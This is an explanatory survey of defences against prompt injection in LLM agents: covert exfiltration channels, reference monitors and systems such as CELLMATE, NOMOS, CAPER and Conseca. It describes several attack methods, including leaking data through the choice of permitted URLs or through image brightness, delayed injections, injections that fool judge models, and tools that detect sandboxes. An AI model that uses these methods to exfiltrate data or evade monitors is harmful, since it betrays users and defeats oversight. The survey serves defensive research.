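Even if every message has a permitted recipient and harmless content, an observer may learn something from when it arrives. In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, Metere (2026) applies Lampson's problem to agents and points out that one bit can always leak, because an agent can choose whether to send a message. The practical aim is therefore to limit how much data can leave this way.

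A choice among N permitted actions can convey at most log₂ N bits. If an agent may open any of 1,000 web pages, each visit can reveal up to about 10 bits to someone who sees which page it chose. A four-digit PIN contains about 13 bits, so two visits could be enough to leak it. Capping the number of visits limits the leak, but it also limits how much research the agent can do.

Claude's web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on a page it had already opened. In July 2026 Willison reported that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had used the sequence of permitted visits to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on the pages it opened. The new rule closes that route but also prevents ordinary browsing from one page to the next.

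*Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a different restriction. OpenAI's agents can open an address automatically only if an independent web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already recorded it. An address that an attacker has built to contain the user's private data is unlikely to be in that index. For other addresses, the agent has to try a different site or the user has to approve the visit after a warning. An agent can still leak information through its choice of public addresses, as Rehberger notes in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* (Embrace The Red) and OpenAI acknowledges. Rehberger suggests preventing repeat visits to the same address within a session, which would reduce the leak but make it harder to check a page for updates.

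Leaks through message timing are easier to control if delays are acceptable. According to Metere, random delays only reduce the information an observer can get from timing, while sending messages on a fixed schedule removes it, though urgent replies would then have to wait. Metere also built a monitor that rewrites messages to remove hidden data and tested it against 15 ways of leaking data. It eliminated the measured leak in all but one, which hid data in the brightness of images. There the monitor could not destroy the hidden signal without ruining the message, so it only limited the leak. These results are encouraging, but an attacker could use a method outside the test, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

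For the inbox assistant, stopping these leaks is less urgent than controlling send_money. The leaks carry little data and can't move money, so an attacker has little reason to use them while an easier channel is open.

### When one rule suits every task

Some of these failures, including the Cowork case, are configuration mistakes that engineers can correct. No ordinary Cowork task requires the agent to upload the user's files to a stranger's Anthropic account, so Anthropic could forbid it for every task. The proxy could also recognize a forbidden upload from the token alone, without knowing what the user had asked for. A fixed rule works well when both conditions hold, as they also do for the web version of Claude Code, whose proxy lets the agent send code only to the permitted branch of a project.

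Engineers still have to find the right rule and keep it up to date. Salesforce's allowlist for images included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and showed that Salesforce's agent could send them customer data. Similarly, the code that wrote debugging output in Hardy's compiler was correct until the company gave the compiler an extra permission.

Better configuration helps less when a legitimate task needs the same action as the attack. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on the coding agent Devin, which has a tool for making a program on its machine reachable from the internet. The attacker used this tool to expose Devin's files. The researchers suggest restricting the tool to a safe range of ports, the numbered connection points on a machine, but note that the right range may depend on the user's request.

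The assistant's payments have the same difficulty. A refund that the user requested and a theft during an inbox summary could use the same session token, the same bank address and the same arguments to send_money.

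## Checking each action against a fixed rule

An engineer who can't take send_money away from the inbox assistant can still restrict how the assistant uses it, usually with a reference monitor. The monitor checks each action the model proposes against a policy, then permits or refuses it. The simplest policies are fixed rules, which stay the same whatever the user asks for. For example, a rule might cap every payment at 50 euros.

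The idea dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) identified the main unsolved problem as a malicious user who has a legitimate account and writes programs to take over the operating system. A hijacked agent poses a similar problem, because it already has permission to use the system. Anderson's panel also doubted that testing could prove a system secure. Teams of testers had succeeded in every known attempt to break into a system, and a failed attempt would not have shown that the system was secure.

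A reference monitor therefore has to meet three requirements:

- Every action must pass through it.
- The programs it controls must have no way to tamper with it.
- It must be small and simple enough for people to verify that it works.

The harness is a natural place for an agent's monitor, since it executes every tool call. But the monitor will miss some actions if a tool can start other programs that act on their own, and an agent that can edit the file containing the rules can tamper with the monitor. A monitor must also be verifiable, which is a reason not to use a language model as one. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that nobody can prove a model will always apply a policy correctly.

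### Two kinds of mistake

A policy defines the set P of trajectories that the monitor permits. Let A be the set of appropriate trajectories, which serve the user's request and do nothing harmful. The monitor wrongly permits a trajectory if it is in P but not in A, and wrongly refuses one if it is in A but not in P.

Suppose the rule is the 50-euro cap and the user asks the assistant to refund Ana's 40 euros. Looking up her payment and sending her 40 euros are both in P and in A. Sending 45 euros to an attacker is in P but not in A, so the cap wrongly permits it. If Ana had paid 60 euros, the correct refund would be in A but not in P, and the cap would wrongly refuse it. A fixed rule keeps P the same even though A changes with each request.

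AgentDojo, the test environment with simulated workplaces, has two measures that roughly track these mistakes. Attack success rate reflects wrongly permitted trajectories, but only those that achieve an attacker's goal the benchmark counts. A drop in utility reflects wrongly refused trajectories.

### What a monitor can enforce by watching

Monitors that only watch a program run cannot enforce some policies. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that observe each step and stop the program just before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or what it might have done instead.

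Schneider proves that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. If a run σ breaks the rule, there must be a definite step at which it does so:

σ ∉ P ⟹ for some i, every run that begins with the first i steps of σ is also outside P

The monitor can then stop the run at step i without losing anything the policy would have allowed. The payment cap is a safety property because the bad step is the call that exceeds the cap. A rule can also depend on earlier steps. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only needs to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, block every later message.

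Other reasonable policies fail the test. A shopper might want to forbid any run in which they pay and the seller never delivers, but at the time of payment the monitor can't determine whether delivery will follow. A guarantee that no user is denied a resource forever also fails, because access could always come later. Adding a maximum waiting time turns this guarantee into a safety property.

Checking each action against a fixed rule fails for a different reason when the rule concerns information flow, meaning what an observer can infer from a program's behaviour. Whether an email reveals the user's bank balance depends partly on whether the assistant would have written something else if the balance had been different, which can't be determined from a single run.

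Schneider's condition is necessary but not sufficient, so these monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. Basin (2012) refined the result by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, the inbox assistant's monitor can block a transfer but can't stop an email from arriving.

Engineers can replace an unenforceable policy with a stricter one that a monitor can enforce. For example, forbidding messages after a file read prevents the program from sending out what it read, but also blocks harmless messages. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies a similar rule for agents. When the agent first reads untrusted content, it permanently loses every tool an injection could misuse. A computer-checked proof shows that injections then leak nothing that the agent wouldn't have revealed anyway. The proof assumes that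 the agent's plan is fixed before it reads anything untrusted and that each injection triggers only one call.

Withdrawing the tools even one step after the agent reads the email gives the attacker a chance to misuse them. The rule also prevents useful work. The inbox assistant could still summarize emails, but it could no longer reply to them or pay a bill it found in one.

If one monitor enforces a safety property P₁ and another enforces P₂, together they enforce P₁ ∩ P₂, the set of trajectories that both permit. An engineer can therefore build a complicated policy from simple rules. Adding a rule never permits anything new, but it may block more legitimate work.

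### Choosing the level of the check

A monitor can apply a rule only if the actions it receives contain the relevant information. The same refund looks very different at different levels:

| Level | What the monitor receives | What a rule could restrict |
|---|---|---|
| System call | Encrypted data for the bank's address | Which addresses the agent contacts |
| Mouse click | A click at some point on the screen | Very little |
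| Web request | A request to the bank's transfer page, with its details | Amount and recipient, if someone has documented the request |
| Tool call | send_money(Ana, 40) | Amount and recipient |

Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with Android, where permissions apply when an app requests a protected service such as the camera. Agents often have no layer between deciding and acting where such permissions could apply. Rules about clicks break easily, and a rule like "don't do anything harmful" is too vague for a monitor to check.

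When each tool does one thing, a tool call reveals much about what the action does. A tool that runs any shell command is harder to control, because many different commands can have the same effect. Rashidi describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub. A language model proposed ways around each list, and the researchers confirmed them by running the commands in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

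### CELLMATE

Browser agents have the same difficulty with clicks. A click may open an email or delete it, depending on what is under the pointer. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) first tried forbidding a browser agent from navigating directly to a certain site, but the agent reached it by searching for it and clicking on the result.

CELLMATE instead checks the web requests the browser sends. Placing an order requires a particular request to the shop's server, no matter how the agent gets to the checkout page. A browser extension intercepts each request and permits or refuses it.

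The monitor also needs a way to match each request to the action it performs. Meng and colleagues propose that a website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which gives each security-relevant request a name such as ViewCart or PlaceOrder. Developers or other trusted people then write policies using these names. One policy might always permit ViewCart, and another might permit PlaceOrder only if the total is at most $50.

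Even this simple cap takes care to enforce. On Amazon, the total appears on the checkout page but not in the order request, so the extension has to read it from the page and store it. The stored total may be wrong if the agent changes a quantity and orders before the page updates, so CELLMATE slows down rapid changes. An agent could also get around the limit by placing two $49 orders, so the monitor can count orders and allow only one.

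The policies are written in advance, but CELLMATE selects among them for each task. A language model reads the user's request and the policy descriptions, but no web pages, so an injection on a page can't influence its choice. The three models tested chose the correct policies for 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and type of website. They were less reliable when a shopping task also required a value such as a spending limit, and got everything right in 81% to 97% of those cases. The user confirms the selection before the agent starts.

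To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a fully hijacked agent on GitLab, a code-sharing site. The scripts tried actions such as deleting projects, stealing access tokens and giving the attacker access. The user's task required only reading and writing issues, which are posts about bugs or planned work. CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks. It increased page-loading time by 7.25% with 100 sitemap entries and by 15% with 300.

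This is good evidence that the monitor enforces its policies, but every attack tested needed an action that the policy already prohibited. CELLMATE doesn't check what a permitted comment contains, so a hijacked agent could still post something harmful. It also depends on websites to publish accurate sitemaps. If a sitemap omits an action or describes it wrongly, the user is no safer than without CELLMATE.

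### NOMOS

Many organizations already have written rules for their staff, which engineers could turn into rules for a monitor. Doing this by hand is slow and error-prone. Rashidi found that research on enforcement generally assumes an honest policy author and does not address errors in writing the policy. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) addresses some of those errors.

NOMOS splits a written policy into clauses, and a language model converts each clause into candidate rules. Each rule lists the tools it covers and a condition chosen from a fixed list, such as "the recipient is unknown". The model does this five times, and a majority vote decides which candidates to keep. An ordinary program checks each candidate for defects and repairs or rejects the faulty ones. The resulting monitor uses no language model and takes a few microseconds per decision. It relies only on the user's messages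 and tool results, so an agent can't get a payment through by claiming that the user approved it.

The checks matter because rules extracted by a model often don't work. One shop's policy required its customer-service agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that authenticate customers. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in one experiment, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

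These checks verify that a rule can operate, but not that it does what the policy's author intended. A telecom policy required agents to confirm that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model produced a rule that forbade payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues caught the error when they replayed old conversations and found that the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs.

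For AgentDojo's banking tasks, NOMOS compiled a one-page policy into three rules:

- The agent may send money only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the transaction history.
- The agent may set a new password only if the user supplied it.
- The agent may not make a change that nothing in the user's messages asks for.

These rules are the same for every request, although the monitor gets some of the facts it needs from the user's messages. The last rule comes closest to checking whether an action serves the request, but its test is crude. It treats any payment to a known recipient as requested, and for other changes it mostly looks for words like "update" or "pay".

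NOMOS reduced the success rate of 288 attacks from 46.5% to zero. The agent still attempted the attacker's action in 122 cases, and the monitor blocked it every time, so the result doesn't depend on the model resisting the injection. Utility without an attack fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, a drop of 8.3 points before rounding. AgentDojo's tool filter reduced utility more and still let 11.8% of attacks succeed.

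The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks. Some of the drop came from runs in which the monitor refused nothing. The clearest example of a wrongly refused task was paying a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself.

The monitor also allowed some harmful payments despite the zero attack success rate. In 8 of the 288 cases, an injection caused a payment to someone already in the transaction history. The rules permit such payments, and AgentDojo doesn't count them as the attacker reaching their goal. With a different model, this happened in 11 of 140 cases. In one of those 11, the user had only asked a question, but the agent sent $40,000 in four instalments.

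Yu and colleagues wrote the banking policy themselves and revised it after seeing how it affected legitimate tasks, so the results may look better than they would elsewhere. A test using an airline's customer-service policy that came with the benchmark partly eases this concern. In that test, the share of state-changing actions that broke the encoded rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the share of runs that completed the task without breaking a rule rose from 32.4% to 47.6%.

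### Where fixed rules work well

Yu and colleagues used the same method in AgentDojo's other three workplaces, with very different costs:

| Workplace | Attack success without NOMOS | Attack success with NOMOS | Utility without NOMOS | Utility with NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
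| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The paper attributes most of the difference to where the agent finds the target of its action. In banking, the user usually names the recipient or has dealt with them before. In Slack, a typical request is to summarize an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The agent has to open a link that it found in a message, which many attacks also require. A rule that permits only links the user has named would therefore block the legitimate request along with those attacks.

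A fixed rule works best when legitimate actions share a simple feature that harmful ones lack, and the monitor can check that feature using information the attacker doesn't control. Payments often meet both conditions. They also have a clear recipient and amount, and a bank is likely to have rules about them already.

### When the check itself fails

A rule only helps if the surrounding code applies it. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a language model. For each one, they used AI agents to work out what the program ought to check, based on a description of its job and without access to the code. After human reviewers checked these requirements, the researchers compared them with the checks in the code.

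About 82% of the calls had checks both before and after, but only 5.3% met all their requirements. Programs often checked that a reply had the right format but not whether the agent was allowed to take the proposed action. Only about 7% of the gaps were part of a route to actual harm, but the figures show that counting checks is a poor way to measure security.

Gemini CLI, a coding agent, has an optional safety check that asks a language model whether a tool call complies with a security policy. The model should decide whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request to the model fails, the code allows the call. Five of the six ways the check can end allow the call. Other parts of the program would block the call if the checker reported an error, but when the checker fails, it returns an approval instead.

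The browser agent Skyvern has a different flaw. In one test, its policy engine correctly denied a click, but the code that carries out clicks never read the decision.

NOMOS had a similar problem during development. A rule that forbids an action under some condition lets the action through if the monitor can't find the fact it needs. One condition read an argument called "recipient", but the email tool's argument was called "recipients", so the rule never blocked anything. In the Slack workplace, rules with this kind of mismatch let 14.3% of attacks succeed. Adding a check that compares the names reduced this to zero, but utility fell from 57.1% to 14.3% because the corrected rules also refused legitimate work.

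The safer design is to refuse an action whenever the check can't determine whether it is allowed. NOMOS does this with preconditions, which block a tool until the monitor has established some fact, such as the user's confirmation. But a missing fact or a brief outage can then stop legitimate work, which gives developers a reason to allow unchecked actions instead. Many of the flaws are easy to fix, though. Weng and colleagues triggered 38 dangerous ones in practice and wrote a small patch for each. Every patch stopped the original attack, and 23 closed the flaw completely.

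### Fixed rules for the inbox assistant

Suppose an engineer limits the inbox assistant to 50 euros per payment and three payments a day. If an attacker hijacks it, the user can lose at most 150 euros a day through send_money. This holds however persuasive the attacker's email is, as long as the monitor works and every payment passes through it. But the limit also stops the assistant from paying a 900-euro rent bill. Raising the per-payment limit to 900 euros would fix that but increase the possible daily loss to 2,700 euros.

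The engineer could add NOMOS's rule about recipients. Ana appears in the transaction history because she paid the user last week, so her refund goes through. The monitor blocks a transfer to an account that appears only in the attacker's email. It also blocks a payment to a new electrician whose account number appears only in an emailed invoice, unless the user types in the number.

An attacker could get into the transaction history by sending the user a small payment first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which AgentDojo's attacks can't exploit, and suggest considering the direction of past payments. The monitor could then accept only people the user has paid before. But Ana has only sent money to the user, so the stricter rule would block the user's refund to her.

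Even if the history contains only honest people, an injected email could make the assistant send Ana 40 euros when the user asked for an inbox summary. The payment is below the cap and goes to a known recipient. Any fixed rule that refused this call based on its recipient and amount would also refuse the refund when the user wanted it.

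## Trying actions in a sandbox before they take effect

A monitor that checks a tool call against a rule can use only the call and what came before it. For many actions, that isn't enough to predict the result. Programmers use the command "make clean" to delete temporary build files, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project called a Makefile. An engineer can instead have the agent run the command on a copy of the project, then inspect the changes before deciding whether to keep them.

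Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, proposed an early version of this idea for agents. They argue that people can often judge a result more easily than the code that produced it. Judging results afterwards is risky unless someone can reverse the bad ones, so their system, GoEx, provides an undo. For files and databases, it can use existing version control and transactions. For other services, a developer or a language model pairs each action with one that reverses it, such as deleting a Slack message after sending it.

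For actions that can't be undone, GoEx relies on damage confinement, which limits the worst that can happen. A user might accept the risk of the agent sending a pizza to the wrong address but not give it access to their bank account. GoEx implements this crudely, by searching the user's request for the name of a service and supplying only that service's credentials. The paper presents a design and doesn't measure how well undo or damage confinement works.

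### One command, step by step

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, apply the approach to coding agents with a system called CAPER. In their example, a user asks the agent to remove the build files and recompile, and the agent proposes "make clean" followed by "make". In one project, the Makefile deletes only the build folder. In another, it also deletes the source code and the project's history. CAPER handles the command in five steps:

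1. It takes a snapshot of the container that holds the project.
2. It runs the command in that container with the network off, and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It compares the files before and after, and lists the changes along with any attempted connections and any credentials the command read.
4. A separate language model, the approver, receives this list and the user's request and decides whether the effects are acceptable.
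5. If the approver allows the command, the container keeps its new state and the agent receives the output. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why, so that it can try another way.

An approver that read only the command would have the same text for both projects. The list of changes tells them apart.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asked the agent to run also destroys a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without any approval, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The same approver model performed very differently depending on what it received:

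| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects from the command and the files mentioned in it prevented slightly more harm, but left the approver so unsure that it also blocked most safe commands. Observing the effects almost eliminated that problem.

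On a broader set of 682 tasks, some containing injected instructions, CAPER reduced harm from 19.7% to 6.7%, but the share of tasks completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%. Neither test included an attacker who had adapted to CAPER. A malicious tool could detect the sandbox and delay its harmful action, or spread a harmful change over several commands that each look harmless.

### Deciding what to keep

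In *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Ef*, Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues describe a tool that runs a command, lists the files it would change and asks the user whether to apply all, some or none of the changes. They designed it for accidents, such as a badly written deletion command that would erase family photos, and not for programs that try to bypass it.

Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, automates the decision with a much simpler test. The sandbox runs read-only commands immediately, blocks a list of destructive ones, and takes a snapshot before running any other command. If that command reports an error, the sandbox restores the snapshot. In Yan's evaluation, it intercepted 100% of high-risk commands and rolled back 100% of failures.

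Each of these figures comes from only 20 attempts, and the high-risk commands were already on the sandbox's own list, so the test doesn't measure how many harmful commands the list misses. If a command deleted the wrong folder without an error, the sandbox would count it as a success and keep the deletion. Yan reports no test with prompt injection. The stated overhead of 14.5% doesn't match the paper's timings, which rise from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds, an increase of 39%.

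The agent can also review its own changes. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built YoloFS, a file system that shows the agent what each command changed and holds all changes until the user commits them. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the changes looked consistent with the goal, so only the user could have caught them.

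Self-review is useful against accidents, but an attacker who has hijacked the agent also controls the review. Even without a hijacking, self-review was less reliable than a separate approver. When Wu and colleagues ran YoloFS on their 102 dangerous tasks and relied on the agent to undo the damage, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% for CAPER.

### Making snapshots fast

Yan's sandbox took an extra 1.8 seconds, mostly to copy a 250-megabyte project. An agent may run hundreds of commands in a session, so these delays add up.

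Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, found that a typical step changes only about 0.005% of the stored files and 12% of the memory in use. DeltaBox therefore saves only the differences. To take a snapshot, it freezes the current layer of files and places an empty layer on top to record later changes. To roll back, it switches to the older layers. It also restores the memory of running programs to the same moment, because a program might otherwise rely on files that no longer exist.

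DeltaBox needs 10.83 milliseconds to take a snapshot, which it does while the agent waits for the model's next response. Rolling back takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. Two existing sandboxes needed between about 425 and 1,070 milliseconds for either operation on the same tasks.

Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox for agents that explore many possible solutions and return to earlier points, and for training such agents. They report results on speed, not on attacks. DeltaBox can undo a step quickly, but something else has to determine which steps to undo.

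### Waiting for more evidence

CAPER decides after each command, when an attack may have only just begun. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) postpones the decision until an action would become irreversible.

In one example, an online guide tells a coding agent to install a hook, a script that runs whenever the agent saves a new version of the code. Many projects use hooks, so refusing to install them would break legitimate work. Kairos writes the hook to a copy of the project that only the agent can access, and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves its code, the hook runs and tries to send out the user's private key. A written policy blocks the transfer, and a judge, which can be a person or a language model, now has good reason to discard the hook.

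Kairos runs the agent in a small virtual machine and checks every file operation and network request that crosses the boundary, including those from scripts the agent wrote. The policy allows actions whose important details come from trusted sources, blocks forbidden ones and sends the rest to the judge. If a request sent to the judge would change something elsewhere, for example by sending a message, Kairos can hold it and give the agent a placeholder reply. If the agent needs the real reply, for example when it fetches a web page, the judge has to decide before the request leaves.

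Because Kairos can hold an action back and perform it later, it can enforce more policies than the monitors in Schneider's proof, which can only let a program continue or stop it.

In AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, Kairos reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with Kairos, about the same as the 82.7% it completed undefended. A strict version that refused every deferred action stopped about as many attacks but completed only 42.7% of the tasks. So the policy provided most of the security, and holding deferred actions to judge them let the agent complete more tasks.

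Holding actions reduced task completion more on a second benchmark, AgentDyn, whose tasks are open-ended. Attack success was 1.7%, compared with a published 37.8% for an undefended agent, but the share of tasks completed under attack was 37.1% instead of 55.5%. Later steps often depended on an action that Kairos was still holding.

These benchmarks simulate their tools inside a program, so Hempel and colleagues connected Kairos to them through an adapter that translated each tool call. They measured the speed of the real virtual machine but didn't use it in the attack tests, and they ran each configuration only once. Most importantly, none of the benchmarks contains an attack whose steps each look legitimate. The hook example illustrates the main advantage of waiting, but nobody has yet measured how large it is.

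### A judge can be fooled too

A language model acting as the judge has to read evidence that an attacker may have partly written, and it has the same difficulty as the agent in telling instructions from data. To decide whether the hook is legitimate, for example, the judge needs to read the guide that recommended it. Even a list of file changes can carry an injection, because it may quote a file's new contents.

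Hempel and colleagues tested this with an attacker that rewrote each injection over six rounds, learning after each round only whether the attack had worked. It succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The successful attacks were on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge treated the document's instructions as the user's own. An attacker who could study the judge more closely would probably do better.

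Kairos limits what a fooled judge can do. The judge has no tools, can release only actions that the policy deferred, and can't overturn a refusal. If the judge's answer is unreadable, Kairos refuses the action. But the policies in these tests contained no outright refusals, so a fooled judge could have released any deferred action.

### Testing an agent before release

Researchers also test agents in sandboxes before release to estimate how often the agents do something harmful. These tests use invented tasks and can lead a developer to fix or withdraw an agent, but they don't stop a harmful action once the agent is in use.

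ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an early example. A language model simulates the tools by making up a plausible result for each call, and a language model then judges whether the agent behaved safely. Testers can try dangerous situations without building the tools or risking real damage. But Wu and colleagues point out that the made-up results are the model's predictions, not the results of running the code. A model without access to the second project's Makefile would probably report that "make clean" had worked normally.

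Later tests give agents working tools and inspect the state of those tools. In *SafeClawBench*, Tian, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave agents sandboxed files, email and databases, and wrote a check for each case to detect a specific harmful change. They also ran the cases without working tools and had a language model judge the agents' written responses. Harm occurred in 347 of the sandbox runs, and the matching written response had passed the judge in 291 of these. The two versions were separate runs, so the agent may sometimes have behaved differently. Even so, an acceptable written response is poor evidence that an agent will act safely when it has tools.

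### Effects that no snapshot can undo

A snapshot covers only the state inside the sandbox. If the inbox assistant sends an email, restoring its files doesn't remove the message from the recipient's inbox. Restoring them also can't undo a password leak or most payments. This is why CAPER turns off the network during its trial runs.

One way around this is to delay the action. *Cordon* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places outward-facing actions in an "effect outbox" and releases them only after checking the whole sequence. The assistant could hold a payment until the end of the task in the same way. The delay gives the judge more evidence, but it doesn't work if the next step depends on the bank's confirmation.

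Another way is to compensate for a mistaken action with a second one. Yan gives the example of an agent that starts a rented server and shuts it down when a later check fails. But compensation can depend on the other party's cooperation, and an attacker who has received 40 euros is unlikely to return them.

A bank could give the user time to cancel a transfer, and Patil and colleagues suggest that services provide a "dry run", which previews the result of an action without performing it. These are the best solutions where they exist, but an engineer building an agent can't add them to a service that someone else runs.

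### What should have changed

Even a complete list of changes doesn't show whether the user wanted them. In another of Wu and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to update a database, and the update tool also deletes three tables. CAPER's comparison shows the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocks the command. If the user had asked the agent to delete those tables, the same change would have been correct.

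CAPER's main test provides little evidence about cases where harm depends on what the user asked for. When the approver received the command and its observed effects, but not the user's request, 1.0% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm and it blocked none of the matching safe tasks, which was better than it did with the full conversation. The hidden tools destroyed source code and other files, which hardly any request would have called for, so the approver could recognize the harm without knowing what the user wanted.

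The inbox assistant's payments are harder to check this way. Even if the bank offered a dry run, the preview of a 40-euro payment to Ana would look the same whether the user had asked for a refund or for a summary of the inbox. A person or program would still have to work out the expected result for each new request.

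## Why the right check depends on the task

The same 40-euro payment to Ana is right after one request and wrong after another, and this is the core of the case against relying on fixed rules. The argument has three premises:

1. A general-purpose agent has tools for many kinds of task.
2. Some calls to those tools are right for one request and wrong for another.
3. A fixed rule gives the same verdict on a call whatever the user has asked for.

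If a user may need the same tool call that an attacker could induce, a fixed rule must either allow the call when the attacker induces it or block it when the user needs it.

The notation for policies makes this more precise. Let A_r be the set of trajectories that are appropriate for request r, and let P be the set that the rule permits. A rule that never refuses legitimate work must permit everything in every A_r. A rule that never permits anything inappropriate can permit only what belongs to all of them:

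⋃ A_r ⊆ P ⊆ ⋂ A_r

Both conditions can hold only if every request has the same appropriate trajectories. The refund and the inbox summary share no appropriate trajectory, because the refund requires a payment and the summary must not involve one.

The argument doesn't apply to actions that are wrong for every ordinary request, such as the uploads in the Cowork attack. It also doesn't establish how many calls fall into the disputed group, which depends on what people use the agent for.

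### A request and its follow-up

Christodorescu and colleagues describe a browser agent on GitLab, the code-sharing site. A user asks the agent to post a comment on issue 745 saying the work is done. The narrowest sufficient policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but gives it no access to the rest of GitLab or the user's browser session. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent now has to read the page but has no reason to write on it. If it posts a comment, it may be following an instruction that a stranger left in the issue.

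A fixed rule could forbid the agent from deleting projects, since neither request requires it. But the rule would have to either allow comments during the summary or block the comment the user asked for in the other request. A phone app rarely has this problem, because its developer can choose suitable permissions before anyone installs the app.

Changing the policy between requests creates another problem, because the agent may already have read text from strangers. The harness could erase the agent's context and start again with a new policy. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this secure, but the agent would lose useful information from the earlier task.

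Keeping the context between tasks is risky because, as Debenedetti and colleagues point out, an attacker could inject an instruction to wait until the agent receives a task with the right tools. If the user asked for the GitLab summary first, an instruction in the issue could take effect later, when the user allowed the agent to comment. The original AgentDojo tests didn't cover this, but *SPA* (2026) uses a version with several consecutive requests, some of which depend on earlier results.

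### Conseca

People can't write a new policy by hand for every request. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, propose that a language model write it instead. Their system, Conseca, works as follows:

1. A policy-writing model receives the user's request, the tool documentation and some trusted context, meaning information that the developer believes attackers can't alter.
2. For each tool, the model decides whether the agent may use it and with what arguments, and gives a reason.
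3. The agent begins the task, reading emails and files as usual. Ordinary code compares each proposed action with the policy.
4. If an action breaks the policy, the code blocks it and sends the reason to the agent, which can try something else.

The policy-writing model, like the one in CELLMATE, never reads text from strangers, so using one model to restrict another is less circular than it may seem. Tiffany and colleagues compare this to a conventional program that uses its trusted starting instructions to work out which privileges it needs, gives up the rest, and only then processes data from the network.

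In one example, Alice asks the agent to find her unread work emails and respond to the urgent ones. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice, only to her company's addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting email because the task doesn't require it. The subject-line rule is probably too strict, since an ordinary reply to an urgent message with the subject "Server down" would fail the check.

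The amount of trusted context also affects the policy. The prototype's policy-writing model receives email addresses and categories, file and folder names, the username and the date. With the addresses, the model could restrict email to Alice's own team instead of the whole company. But an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction, so trusting more information gives an attacker more ways to influence the policy.

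Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca with an agent on a simulated office computer. They wrote 20 tasks, such as removing duplicate files and emailing a report about them, and ran each task five times under each policy:

| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Permissive fixed policy (everything except deletion) | 12.2 | No |
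| Restrictive fixed policy (no changes) | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Conseca completed almost as many tasks as the permissive policy. Both usually failed on the same two tasks, which involved making notes or summaries from emails and which the unrestricted agent could complete. Tsai and Bagdasarian explain that the policies blocked steps that weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty summary file, and their simple agent couldn't find another way. The restrictive policy was bound to score zero because every task required some change to files or email. It would have done better if some of the tasks had been simple questions.

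The last column of the table comes from a test in which the researchers added an email from an employee asking for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to an address at the company. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorize emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails", where the user had arguably asked for it.

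This is what a task-dependent check should do, but the evidence is limited. The test used one planted message and invented tasks, and the paper reports no attack success rate. Nobody tried to write an email that would get around the policies. The exception is also risky, because when a user asks the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails, anyone who can send one can influence what the agent does.

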